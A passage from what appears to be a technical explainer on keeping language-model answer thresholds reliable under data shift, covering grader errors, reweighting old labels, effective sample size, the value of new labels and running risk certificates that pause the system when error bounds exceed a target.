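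The 0.6 similarity cut-off in the LEC experiments by Wang, Aniri and colleagues could mark an answer with one wrong name or date as correct, and an unusually worded right answer as wrong. On TriviaQA, LEC accepted all of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers at a 15% target, which suggests that the cut-off marked roughly 85% of the model's answers as correct. Wang, Ye and colleagues graded by alias matching and found that the same model answered only 45% of questions correctly. The two studies' prompts and question samples may also differ, but the difference in grading probably explains much of the gap.

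Monitoring with the same grader repeats its mistakes, so the measured error rate can look steady while the true rate is too high. To detect this, people have to regrade a random sample of answers. If the measured rate is 8.4% and 3% of the answers marked right are wrong, the true rate is about 11%, assuming all the answers marked wrong are wrong. If many answers marked wrong are actually right, the threshold is probably too strict.

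### Reweighting old labels

When only the mix of questions has changed, an operator can reuse the old labels by giving more weight to the kinds of question that have become more frequent. If questions about rare conditions were half of the calibration set and are now 80% of traffic, each of them gets a weight of 80/50 = 1.6, and each question about a common condition gets 20/50 = 0.4.

Uneven weights make the sample less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). With 500 accepted answers of each kind, the 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 735 equally weighted ones. If rare conditions had gone from 5% of the answers to 95%, the effective size would be about 55, and the test could permit about one error.

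The correction by Aldirawi and colleagues for a fixed grid of thresholds extends to weighted data. The extension assumes that the weights and their maximum, W, are known, and the correction grows in proportion to W. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 questions, the 5.6-point correction rises to 9.0 points at W = 1.6 and 11.3 points at W = 2, which exceeds a 10% target. In practice the operator has to estimate the weights, and Aldirawi and colleagues leave a guarantee for that case to future work.

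Lawal and colleagues tested weighted calibration on seven engineering datasets. The method abstains when it can't give a finite prediction interval. Under a moderate shift, it abstained on at most 1% of cases when the effective sample size was above 120, but on 54% at a size of 12 and 76% at a size of 7. Knowing the exact weights did not reduce abstention. When the new conditions lay largely or wholly outside the old ones, the method abstained on an average of 85% of cases. Reweighting also can't detect or correct for a change in the right answers to the same inputs.

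New labels are often the better investment. Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge and compared several ways of setting the threshold.

| Calibration data | Retention on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|
| Old labels only | 29% |
| Old labels, reweighted | 38% |
| 50 new labels | 28% |
| 100 new labels | 56% |
| 500 new labels | 70% |
| Old labels plus 500 new ones | 42% |

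A hundred new labels did better than reweighting all the old ones, and mixing the old labels back in made the result worse.

### Running risk certificates

A running certificate tests the live system instead of relying on the original calibration. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws a random sample from a window of recent cases, obtains labels for it and computes an upper bound on the window's error rate. The bound stays valid when checked repeatedly. If it exceeds the target, the system stops answering and hands cases to people, and the operator can retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

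The method works under any kind of change, but it needs correct, prompt labels for cases chosen uniformly at random, so user complaints are not a suitable sample. Lamaakal and colleagues bound the error rate over all cases in the window, so an operator with a selective-risk target should include only accepted answers in the window.

The certificate can also lag behind a sudden change. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 25% in the last 100 cases of a 1,000-case window, the average over the window is only 7%.

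Using too few labels leads to needless shutdowns. With 100 labels per window and a 10% target, a single exact test permits only four errors. A system with a true error rate of 5% would fail 56% of these checks, and one with a rate of 8% would fail 91%. With 500 labels, the test permits 38 errors, and the system with the 5% error rate would almost always pass. A bound that allows repeated checking is wider, so it needs more labels for the same result.

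During a shutdown, the model can keep producing answers in the background. The operator can then label a random sample of the answers that the threshold would have accepted, to test whether it is safe to resume.
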